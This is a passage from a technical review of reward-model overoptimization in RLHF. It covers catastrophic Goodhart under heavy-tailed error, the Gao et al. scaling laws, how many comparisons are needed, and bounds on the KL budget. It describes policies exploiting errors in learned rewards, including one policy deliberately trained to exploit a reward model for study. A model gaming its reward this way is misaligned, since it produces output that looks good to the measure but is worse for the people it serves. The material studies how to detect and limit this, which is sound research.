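With c = 10 and a base chance of t^(−3), the policy raises the chance at t = 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, which requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. At t = 1 million, the required divergence drops to 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, it stays near 10 nats at both thresholds. With a normal tail, it rises from 5,000 nats at t = 1,000 to 5 million at t = 1 million.

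If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy so close to the base policy gets nearly the same true reward, so its high learned reward is almost entirely error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Despite the name, the true reward ends up near the base policy's level, not disastrously below it.

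More comparisons do not solve this problem if they shrink the errors without changing the shape of the tail. If every error is divided by ten, a heavy-tailed distribution stays heavy-tailed and the theorem still applies. Capping C helps, because the bound √(C × mean squared error) holds for any error distribution with a finite mean square and falls as the errors shrink. A forum post, *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, makes the similar point that true reward still improves under heavy-tailed error if the density ratio of every action is capped. Sriraman and Block's selection from the top N/M outputs imposes this kind of cap.

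The theorem shows that bad policies exist within any KL budget, but training may not find them. A developer can rule them out by clipping the learned reward to a fixed range. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping causes its own errors when the true reward has extreme values. For example, clipping a trading system's rewards removes the incentive to avoid huge losses.

Light tails alone do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. The result depends on independence. Suppose the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the learned reward is exact except for outputs whose true reward is within one standard deviation of the mean, where it has normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise averages zero at every level of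 true reward, but the highest learned rewards belong almost entirely to these noisy outputs, so selecting for them can never raise the average true reward much above 1.

### Tails in actual reward models

Researchers can't measure the tail of the error directly without knowing the true reward, so they look at the learned reward instead. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B, an open reward model, and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. A smaller reward model's scores on random text also looked light-tailed, but Starling's were ambiguous.

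They also searched directly for text that Starling scores highly. The best example they found was so improbable that a policy returning it 1% of the time would use 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average learned reward. This is weak evidence of safety, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Likewise, 16,000 samples provide little information about outputs with a base probability of one in a million.

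Zhang and colleagues report that widely used open reward models still look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so to study heavy tails they made a learned reward more extreme. They raised the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign. This change affects training but would not affect best-of-N. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the altered scores and used a larger reward model as the gold reward.

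Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the base policy. Zhang and colleagues also tried penalties based on Rényi divergences, which include log C and versions that weigh large density ratios even more heavily. With these, the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off. Part of the difference may come from stronger regularization overall, because they gave every penalty the same coefficient and these Rényi divergences are never smaller than the KL divergence.

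Zhang and colleagues also found heavier tails, without changing the scores, when they trained a policy specifically to exploit a recent 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-V2 series. Under a KL penalty, a separate reward model's score again rose and then fell. Measurements on ordinary outputs may therefore miss the extreme scores that an optimizer finds.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, find that reward tails differ widely between prompts. They drew 1,024 answers to each of 500 prompts and estimated each prompt's tail from its highest scores. Their estimates range from light to heavy, but they use these words differently from Kwa and colleagues. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many outputs score close to 1. In their model, 79% of outputs score above 0.9 at a tail index of 10, compared with one in ten billion at an index of 0.1.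 A heavy tail in this sense does not imply the unbounded errors behind catastrophic Goodhart.

Hsu and colleagues argue for optimizing aggressively when high scores are rare and conservatively when they are common. When high scores are common, pushing further towards the top score mostly exploits errors. Their method chooses a penalty between KL and chi-squared for each prompt. In tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions with N up to 1,024, plain best-of-N often overoptimized and InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. The adaptive method generally reached a higher true reward than InferenceTimePessimism, without best-of-N's later decline. However, its tail estimates are noisy with fewer than about 50 draws.

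Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization even though reward models generally look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true reward are not independent. Features that inflate the learned reward may also make an output worse. A developer cannot detect this dependence from the distribution of learned rewards alone, so they have to track both the learned reward and some measure of the true reward as optimization proceeds.

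## What have experiments found as the number of comparisons grows?

To observe overoptimization, an experimenter has to measure the true reward at many stages of optimization. This is expensive to do with people, because the differences between stages are small and each measurement takes many judgments. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by using a large reward model in place of people, and published the first careful measurement of how the true reward responds to optimization.

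### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Its score served as the gold reward. The stand-in labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from the base policy, always preferring the answer with the higher gold reward, so the labels contained no random disagreement. Gao and colleagues held back 10,000 of these comparisons for testing and used the remaining 90,000 to fit learned rewards with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each learned reward and tracked the gold reward.

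Two formulas fitted the results. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, they are

best-of-N: R = d × (α − β × d),

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d).

R is the gain in gold reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold reward. The coefficient α sets how fast the gain grows at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down as the policy moves away from the base policy. Both coefficients depend on the optimization method and the learned reward. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to the base policy, because its slope there is infinite.

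The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at 4 nats, or about N = 150, the optimized policy becomes worse than the base policy only beyond 16 nats, which would take 24 million draws. For reinforcement learning, the curve returns to zero at e², or about 7.4, times the KL divergence of the peak. These figures extrapolate the formulas a long way, since the largest best-of-N run, with N up to 60,000, reached only about 10 nats. The best-of-N formula correctly predicted that run, although Gao and colleagues had chosen it from runs with N up to 1,000.

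With all 90,000 training comparisons, larger reward models had a steadily smaller β. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to features, such as length, that stop indicating quality in answers far from the labelled ones. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less gold reward than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

One of Gao and colleagues' prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter learned reward, best-of-10 returned the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a learned reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about tornadoes, with a learned reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer. The gold reward is therefore sometimes wrong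 too, and the experiment measures only how well a small model approximates it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. At a given KL divergence, a stronger penalty raised the learned reward but did not measurably raise the gold reward, so it worked like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, another chapter of the RLHF textbook, says instead that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, though training may need more steps to reach that divergence. If Gao and colleagues are right, a penalty only helps a developer stop in time, and raising the peak gold reward requires a better learned reward.

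### The threshold near 2,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues kept the reward model at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons, n. For best-of-N, they also tried every combination of n and reward-model size. More comparisons gave a higher gold reward and less overoptimization. However, α and β changed less regularly with n than with the number of parameters, so they found no clean law. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later fitted one to a sweep from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

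Below about 2,000 comparisons, learned rewards of every size were barely better than chance at predicting held-out labels, and optimizing against them hardly raised the gold reward. Above 2,000, all of them improved with more data. Larger ones generally improved faster, but they did not need many fewer comparisons to start improving.

One possible explanation was that training on so few comparisons takes too few steps. Gao and colleagues tested this by training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons, which takes as many steps as one pass over 8,000. A model that always gives each answer a probability of one half has a loss of log 2, or 0.6931.

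| Distinct comparisons | Passes | Held-out loss | Improvement on chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.6861 | 0.0070 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.6839 | 0.0093 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.6549 | 0.0383 |

The extra passes did not change the gold reward, whereas the new comparisons raised it substantially. The new comparisons also lowered the loss 14 times as much as the extra passes did. For scale, a calibrated model that is equally confident about every pair has a loss of 0.6861 when it orders 56% of pairs correctly and 0.6549 when it orders 64% correctly.

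The learned reward begins to contain usable information at 2,000 comparisons, but that does not make it safe to optimize against. With 90,000 comparisons, the gold reward still rose and then fell. A learned reward below the 2,000 threshold may even do less harm than one above it, because it chooses outputs almost at random, which returns the base policy's average quality.

The 2,000 figure may not carry over to other settings either. Gao and colleagues report that the similar threshold for large and small models contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be an artifact. Their labels were also free of noise. Flipping a fraction η of labels at random usually multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 1/(1 − 2η)². If 25% of labels were flipped, that factor would be 4, which suggests a threshold nearer 8,000.

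### Why developers usually make only one pass

Training a reward model more than once on the same human-labelled comparisons can make it worse. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) starts from an observation in the InstructGPT work that a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons can start to rise after one pass over the training comparisons.

They trace this to pairs with very few judgments, like the single comparison in the four-output example. Each further pass over the data widens the fitted gap for such a pair, even when the judgment was a fluke. In theory the problem disappears as n grows, provided that the same pairs are compared repeatedly. In a language dataset, new comparisons mostly involve new pairs, so the number of judgments per pair stays low however large n becomes.

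As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues update the labels as well as the model. After each pass, the algorithm moves every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction. Predictions for pairs with many judgments still settle near the true win rates, while pairs with only one or two judgments have little influence. Zhu and colleagues report that this method improves reward training in small simulated problems and with neural networks.

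Smoothing limits the damage from training repeatedly on the same comparisons, but it adds no information about what people prefer. A developer who has run out of comparisons therefore cannot make up for the shortage with more computation on the ones they have.

### Does held-out loss predict robustness?

A developer can lower the held-out loss by adding comparisons or by using a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two learned rewards with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimization, however that loss was reached. They plotted the loss against the gold reward after best-of-1,000 sampling and described the result as weak evidence for the hypothesis. If the hypothesis held in general, a developer could judge whether n is large enough by measuring the loss on a test set, without optimizing against the learned reward.

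Accuracy on held-out comparisons improves slowly with n. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a rough formula for human judgments of helpfulness:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(parameters / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(n / 80,000).

Multiplying the number of comparisons by ten therefore helps about twice as much as multiplying the number of parameters by ten. If the logarithms are natural, it adds about 3.5 percentage points. The formula holds only under narrow conditions. On a dataset of summaries, the learning curves changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. Scaling was also less predictable when the training data included attempts to provoke harmful answers.

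Recent work gives a reason to doubt that held-out accuracy is a sufficient test. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied language models that judge creative writing by reading two stories and naming the better one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes and used it as the gold standard. This judge then relabeled about 21,800 further pairs, which were used to train smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and others gave only the verdict.

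The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. But when Raychev and colleagues trained policies against both kinds, the policies trained against verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge in seven of eight matched settings.

Training on the comparisons raised the accuracy of one of the reasoning judges, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy trained against this improved judge peaked at 803 on the gold judge's Elo scale, a rating computed from wins and losses as in chess, but fell to 501 by step 460. The policy trained against the same judge before this training was at 542 at that step. Training the judge therefore led to a much better peak but a worse policy at step 460.

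Raychev and colleagues do not refute the hypothesis of Gao and colleagues, because they measured accuracy instead of loss, and their two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in format. A follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive. But their results do mean that a developer cannot use held-out accuracy to tell which of two differently built rewards will withstand more optimization.

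### How many comparisons working systems use

Published datasets range from a few thousand comparisons to tens of millions, and the largest rely least on paid labellers. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early study of preference modelling, from 2021, had only 5,000 human comparisons. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained their own models on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one.

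Vote counts favor older comments, which have had more time to collect votes. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) therefore counts a Reddit comment as preferred only if it was posted later and still scored higher. For images, *PosterReward* (2026) describes HPDv3, a dataset with more than a million annotated comparisons.

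The largest set of all belongs to Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million public pairs and kept 26 million.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | trained annotators |
| Skywork Reward Preference | 80,000 | public datasets, filtered by rules and people |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | a language model |
| SHP | 385,000 | Reddit votes |
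| HPDv3 (images) | 1.17 million | annotators |
| WorldPM | 15 million | Stack Exchange votes |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 26 million | public datasets, checked by people and language models |

Newer datasets are not always larger. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trained its reward models on 130,000 comparisons. *RightDiff* (2026) trained its generative reward model on 50,000, then on 5,000 difficult ones that the model had judged correctly in only two to six of eight attempts.

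The Skywork-Reward-V2 experiments used comparisons that had been checked in different ways, which suggests one reason why dataset size alone is a poor guide. Human annotators checked a small part of the data under a strict protocol, using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the human-checked ones as examples. Reward models and language models filtered most of the data without further human help.

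When Liu and colleagues trained on 12 million additional pairs without this filtering, the reward model did no better than their starting model. With filtering, about 290,000 pairs were enough for their 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a separate test of one filtering round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3 points.

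These numbers are weak evidence of how many comparisons are enough for safe optimization. Most of the benchmarks behind them measure how often a reward model orders a fixed set of answers correctly, and none of the experiments was designed to find the n at which optimization stops doing harm. Zhang and colleagues produced overoptimization with a Skywork-V2 model, so even 26 million comparisons did not make its learned reward safe to optimize without limit.

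Dataset sizes also reflect budgets. Lambert calls a contract of about $500,000 small and expects developers to throw out much of the data from its first weeks. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human comparisons and how they collected them. For the latest commercial models, even the split between human and AI labels is unknown.

### Experiments that score the optimized policy

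A few experiments vary the number of comparisons and then measure the outputs of the optimized policy. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports that more training data for the reward model improved best-of-N results on mathematics, coding and other tasks. New prompts helped more than additional answers to the same prompts. The data included answers marked right or wrong as well as comparisons, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of comparisons.

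Reinforcement learning produced much smaller gains than best-of-N. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model, the average score across five benchmarks rose from 50.7 to 52.3. Further training kept raising the learned reward but improved the benchmark scores only marginally. Hou and colleagues suspect that the cause may be either errors in the learned reward or the training method itself.

The best number of comparisons can depend on how the results are judged, as Wang and colleagues show most clearly. They saved reward models at different points in the single pass over 15 million forum comparisons and used each one for best-of-256. They tested the results on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, two benchmarks that use a language model as judge. With their 72-billion-parameter reward model, results on AlpacaEval were best after 0.6 million comparisons, while results on Arena Hard kept improving until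 10 million.

Answer length is the likely explanation, because the reward models came to give shorter answers higher scores with more training. The Arena Hard judge is instructed to look for concise answers, whereas AlpacaEval scores rise with length unless the evaluators correct for it. A developer who used AlpacaEval as the true reward would conclude that collecting more than 0.6 million comparisons did harm.

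Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three smaller datasets, with and without training it on the forum comparisons first, and tested each version with best-of-64 on Arena Hard.

| Fine-tuning dataset | Comparisons | Score without forum data | Score with forum data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 67.9 | 72.1 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 72.4 | 74.6 |

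The score rises with n, but without the forum data, a dataset more than 100 times as large raised it by only 6.5 points, and the datasets differ in many ways besides size. Adding the 15 million forum votes to HelpSteer2 raised the score more than switching to UltraFeedback did. Cheap comparisons from a different source can therefore replace some of the expensive ones, though they help less as the expensive dataset grows.

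Choosing comparisons carefully can also make up for having few of them. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), a policy trained by direct preference optimization on a selected 10% of the human data reached a win rate of 37.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The policy trained on the full dataset peaked at 36.5%, after 64% of the data. The half-point difference may be noise, but the other 90% of the comparisons evidently added little. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on a cleaner subset of a well-known dialogue dataset can produce a better policy.

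In the largest controlled experiment, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter model with up to 200,000 comparisons (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026). A much larger reward model, itself trained on human feedback, simulated the labels and also judged the resulting policies. The conventional method collects all comparisons from the base policy before training. It needed 200,000 comparisons to reach a win rate that a method that collected them during training reached with fewer than 20,000.

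For the conventional method, Asghari and colleagues saved the policy at regular intervals and kept the version with the highest win rate on a test set, as judged by the simulated labeller. Aouad and colleagues report the gold reward at the best N they tried. Both results show how good a policy can become if optimization stops at the right point, which both groups used the true reward to find.

A developer without a simulator has to use further human comparisons to find the point where the true reward starts to fall. If 1,000 people vote on each saved policy, its measured win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true reward can fall enough to lower the win rate by a point or two before anyone notices.

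## How far may a policy be optimized for a given number of comparisons?

A developer who cannot track the true reward during optimization has to choose the KL budget K in advance, and the right budget presumably grows with the number of comparisons n. In a simplified model, Aouad and colleagues prove that the possible gain in true reward grows only as the square root of K or of log n, whichever is smaller. They conclude that K should grow like log n.

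### A model of selection with limited data

The model starts with a large stock of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p, and the policy must return a relevant one. The developer has n comparisons, on pairs that someone picked without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The base policy picks responses without regard to their rewards, so its average true reward is μ. The optimized policy may use the comparisons in any way, as long as its average KL divergence from the base policy is at most K. Its gain is its average true reward minus μ.

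Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well comparisons made for some prompts carry over to others. Their model resembles the one in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, where an agent also selects from many outcomes with limited information about the true reward. The difference is that they limit data and optimization separately. Their main result is

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pn)}).

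The part with n follows from counting. The n comparisons involve at most 2n different responses, of which at most 2pn are relevant on average. They give no information about any other response, so all the others are worth μ on average. No policy can therefore do better than someone who knows the exact rewards of the compared, relevant responses and picks the best one, or settles for μ if all of them are below average. Let Z be that person's gain. For any positive number t,

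e^(tZ) ≤ 1 + sum over compared, relevant responses of e^(t × (reward − μ)),

because e^(tZ) is always one of the terms on the right. For a normal distribution, each term in the sum averages e^(t²σ²/2), so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pn) × e^(t²σ²/2). Jensen's inequality puts e^(t × average of Z) below the same limit. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pn)/t + tσ²/2.

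This holds for every t. The right side is smallest at t = √(2 log(1 + 2pn))/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log(1 + 2pn)).

The part with K uses a standard inequality. The average of any quantity f under the optimized policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the base policy. With f = t × (reward − μ), this becomes

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2,

which has the same form as before, so the same choice of t gives σ√(2K).

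The square root appeared earlier in Russo and Zou's *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015), which studied researchers who look at their data before deciding which result to report. Suppose a researcher measures how strongly each of 2,000 genes is related to weight loss and reports the strongest result. If the estimates contain only normal noise with standard deviation σ, the reported one is too high by at most σ√(2 log 2,000), or 3.9σ, on average. Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves that when the tails of the reward are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the limit σ√(2K) holds for every policy, whatever algorithm produced it. This is consistent with the √K rise that Gao and colleagues observed in 2022.

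### How close a policy can come to the limit

To show that the limit is nearly achievable, Aouad and colleagues choose √(2n) responses, rounded down (774 for 300,000 comparisons), and compare every pair once. If the labels have no noise, these comparisons determine the responses' complete order. For each prompt, the policy draws a random subset of at most e^K of the relevant responses and returns the best one. Choosing one of e^K equally likely responses uses at most K nats, so the policy stays within its budget.

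For large budgets, its gain approaches

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(p√(2n))}).

Because n now appears under a square root, the logarithm is about half as large as in the upper limit, and the gain is smaller by a factor of up to √2. The gap is somewhat wider at realistic sizes. With p = 1 and no limit on K, the best of 774 responses is about 3.2σ above the mean, while the upper limit for 300,000 comparisons is 5.2σ. Part of the gap arises because the pairs must be fixed in advance, which rules out a knockout tournament, where later pairs depend on earlier results. With noise-free labels, such a tournament finds the best of n + 1 responses in n comparisons.

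If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy ranks the responses by their share of wins. The loss from ranking errors goes to zero as n grows, so the law still has the same form. But the proof's bound on this loss is too loose to be useful at realistic sizes. If a response wins 73% of the time against one that is σ worse, the bound falls below σ only beyond roughly 10⁷⁰ comparisons, although the actual loss is surely far smaller.

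### The rule for the KL budget

The table gives the ceiling on the gain when K is large enough not to matter.

| Comparisons | log(1 + 2n), in nats | Ceiling for p = 1 | Ceiling for p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 | 3.8σ | 2.3σ |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.2σ | 4.2σ |
| 26 million | 17.8 | 6.0σ | 5.1σ |

With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the cost by 500 and raises the ceiling by 37%.

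Increasing the budget K raises the ceiling on the gain only until K reaches log(1 + 2pn). Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow like log(pn), which adds 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in comparisons. If no policy can do better than the one in their construction, the increase is only half that, because that policy's gain stops growing at log(p√(2n)).

Best-of-N uses about log N − 1 nats, so under this rule N can grow in proportion to n. The worst-case calculation for best-of-N also made N proportional to n, but with a very different constant. In that example, keeping the error bound at 0.1 required 2,500 comparisons per draw, whereas the rule with p = 1 allows about five draws per comparison. The rule is therefore more useful for adjusting a budget that has already proved safe than for choosing a first one, because choosing a first one requires p, which nobody knows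 how to measure. The choice of p matters, since lowering it from 1 to 0.01 reduces the budget by 4.6 nats.

### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena. They paired the answers so that each appeared in one comparison, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average true reward over all values of N.

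They also tried an idealized version of KL-regularized training, in which they reweighted the 8,192 answers to each prompt in proportion to exp(r̂/β) instead of training a policy.

They fitted a curve of the form a + b × f(n) to each set of results, using four choices of f and leaving a and b free. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve accounts for.

| Learned reward | Labels | Optimization | √log n | log n | √n | n |
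|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | noise-free | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | noise-free | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to n or √n. They hardly distinguish √log n from log n for the smallest model, and with noisy labels log n fits slightly better. Statistical tests favour √log n for the two larger models when labels are noise-free. The two curves are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. If they agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most 4% of the total rise. Even at 30 million comparisons, the rise would be only about 10% larger under log n than under √log n.

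None of the four curves levels off. One might expect the gain to level off eventually, because a learned reward that matched the true reward perfectly could not be improved. A curve that does level off might fit these results equally well.

The smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers all 1,000, so n and the number of prompts rise together. Hou and colleagues found that new prompts help more than further answers to the same prompts, so a developer who adds comparisons on old prompts may gain less than the curve predicts. The close fit also makes a threshold near 2,000 comparisons, like the one Gao and colleagues reported, unlikely for these models, since the smallest models in the fit had fewer comparisons than that. The newer models may lack such a threshold because they start with more knowledge of what makes an answer good.

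### Does the experiment confirm the model?

The experiment supports slow growth with n, but the theorem's mechanism probably doesn't cause it. At N = 8,192, best-of-N uses 8.0 nats, which caps the gain at 4.0σ. With p = 1, the limit from the data exceeds 4.0σ once n passes about 1,500, so the theorem's ceiling would stay flat over most of the range. For the data to remain the tighter limit up to 300,000 comparisons, p would have to be below about 0.005. The fits don't determine p, because with a and b free they test only the curve's shape, not its height.

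A larger problem is that the model treats all rewards as independent, so comparing some responses gives no information about others. In the model, a response that has won one noise-free comparison is worth 0.56σ more than the average response. If each response appears in only one comparison, no policy can gain more than this, however large n is. The answers to the 128 test prompts never appeared in any comparison, so the model, taken literally, predicts no gain on those prompts. Any gain there comes from generalization, which the model leaves out.

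Generalization can also raise the gain above the theorem's ceiling. Suppose the true reward is either a response's length or minus its length, with lengths normally distributed. One noise-free comparison reveals which it is, and best-of-8,192 then gains about 3.8σ, compared with a ceiling of 1.5σ for one comparison. Real rewards lie between this case and complete independence, so log(1 + 2pn) is not a limit on what learned rewards can achieve.

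The assumption of normal rewards matters less for the upper limit, since the proof works for any distribution whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. It does affect how close a policy can come to that limit. Aouad and colleagues plotted the true rewards of all 8,192 answers to four prompts and found that each distribution had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. For tasks with a right answer, the limit can be too high to be useful. If the base policy is right half the time, σ is 0.5 and the limit at 8 nats is a gain of 2, but accuracy cannot rise by more than 0.5.

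A reward model supplied all the labels, so the experiment does not measure the effect of errors that people share. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy. They reweighted a fixed set of answers, which cannot produce an answer outside that set, whereas reinforcement learning can move towards text that the base policy would almost never write. They leave human preferences and policy training for future work.

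### A ceiling does not explain a decline

Aouad and colleagues' theorem does not imply their warning that a budget growing faster than log(pn) risks overoptimization. The learned reward in their construction equals the posterior mean, which is the average true reward of a response given the comparisons, so it can never cause a decline.

Suppose a policy chooses a response using only the comparisons and the prompt. For any given set of comparison results, the true reward of response i averages r̂(i), whatever the reason for choosing it. Averaging over all choices gives

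average true reward of the policy = average learned reward of the policy.

Maximizing this learned reward within a budget K therefore also maximizes the expected true reward within that budget. A larger K only adds policies to choose from, so in the model, a developer who sets K too high wastes computation but does not lower the expected true reward.

In practice, a learned reward is usually the single best-fitting estimate found by minimizing the logistic loss, rather than a posterior mean. Suppose response C has won its only comparison and response D has won 95 of 100 noise-free comparisons with random opponents. The posterior mean is about 1.6σ above average for D and 0.56σ for C. But ranking by share of wins puts C first, so an optimizer that can reach more responses like C finds more lucky winners. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues more generally that a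 decision based on a point estimate discards uncertainty and tends to turn out worse than predicted. The posterior mean, however, is correct only if the developer starts from the right assumptions about how rewards are distributed.

As stated, the theorem also limits only gains. Within the model, the same proof with the signs reversed shows that the average true reward can't fall more than σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pn)}) below μ. Mroueh's limit also applies in both directions. At 8 nats it allows a loss of 4σ, so the average output could be as bad as the worst of about 30,000 outputs from the base policy.

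The model also omits one likely cause of harm. Its base policy's probabilities don't depend on reward, so its rare responses are no worse on average than its common ones. A real language model's rare outputs include most gibberish, so training can lower quality just by making rare outputs more likely.

### What makes the true reward fall

If the learned and true rewards are jointly normal over the base policy's outputs, the average true reward is a linear function of the learned reward. Selecting for a higher learned reward then either raises the average true reward throughout or lowers it throughout, so it cannot rise and then fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that it rises whenever the true reward varies more than the error, even if the true reward and the error are correlated.

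They also construct a case in which a link between the error and the true reward does harm. The true reward is never negative and averages 1, and large errors occur mostly on outputs with a low true reward. If the chance of an error above t falls as 1/t², the average true reward of outputs with a learned reward above t also falls as 1/t². Outputs with a learned reward above 20 then have an average true reward of only about 1/400. Kwa and colleagues showed that when the error is heavy-tailed but independent of the true reward, the true reward returns to the base policy's level. In the constructed case it falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter. The example is artificial, but it shows that the link between error and true reward can matter more than the size of the errors.

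In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh derives a possible decline by assuming that the learned reward overestimates more as the policy moves away from the base policy. If the overestimate is at least δ for each nat, the gain is at most about

σ√(2K) − δK.

This has the same form as the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N, d × (α − β × d) with d = √K. Their formula peaks at K = α²/(4β²), where its value is α²/(4β). If α stays fixed and the peak value grows like √log n, as in the results of Aouad and colleagues, then β shrinks like 1/√log n and the best K grows like log n. This gives the same rule for the budget without assuming independent rewards. The support is weak, though, because Gao and colleagues found that both α and β changed irregularly with n.

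The decline also appears when the true reward is whether an answer is correct, as Huang and colleagues found with the OASST reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applied best-of-N with the same reward model to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and compared it with a method that penalizes unusual answers. In that method, a small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and a large prediction error marks an answer as unusual. The table gives accuracy at the best N and at N = 512 (about 5.2 nats) on GSM8K and on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks.

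| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Learned reward and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K without new comparisons, so the safe amount of optimization for a given n also depends on how the method handles unfamiliar outputs. On BigBench-Hard, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the learned reward worked best, even though Yu and colleagues had trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K problems.

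## Do fresh comparisons on the new policy's outputs lower the number needed?

As a developer optimizes a policy, it moves towards outputs that are rare in the labelled data, where the learned reward is least reliable. The developer could try to collect enough comparisons in advance to cover every output the policy might produce, or collect them as the policy changes. In the second approach, called online or iterated RLHF, the developer optimizes the policy a little, has labellers compare its new outputs, refits the learned reward and repeats. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that production systems rarely stop after a single pass.

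### Why the loop repairs coverage

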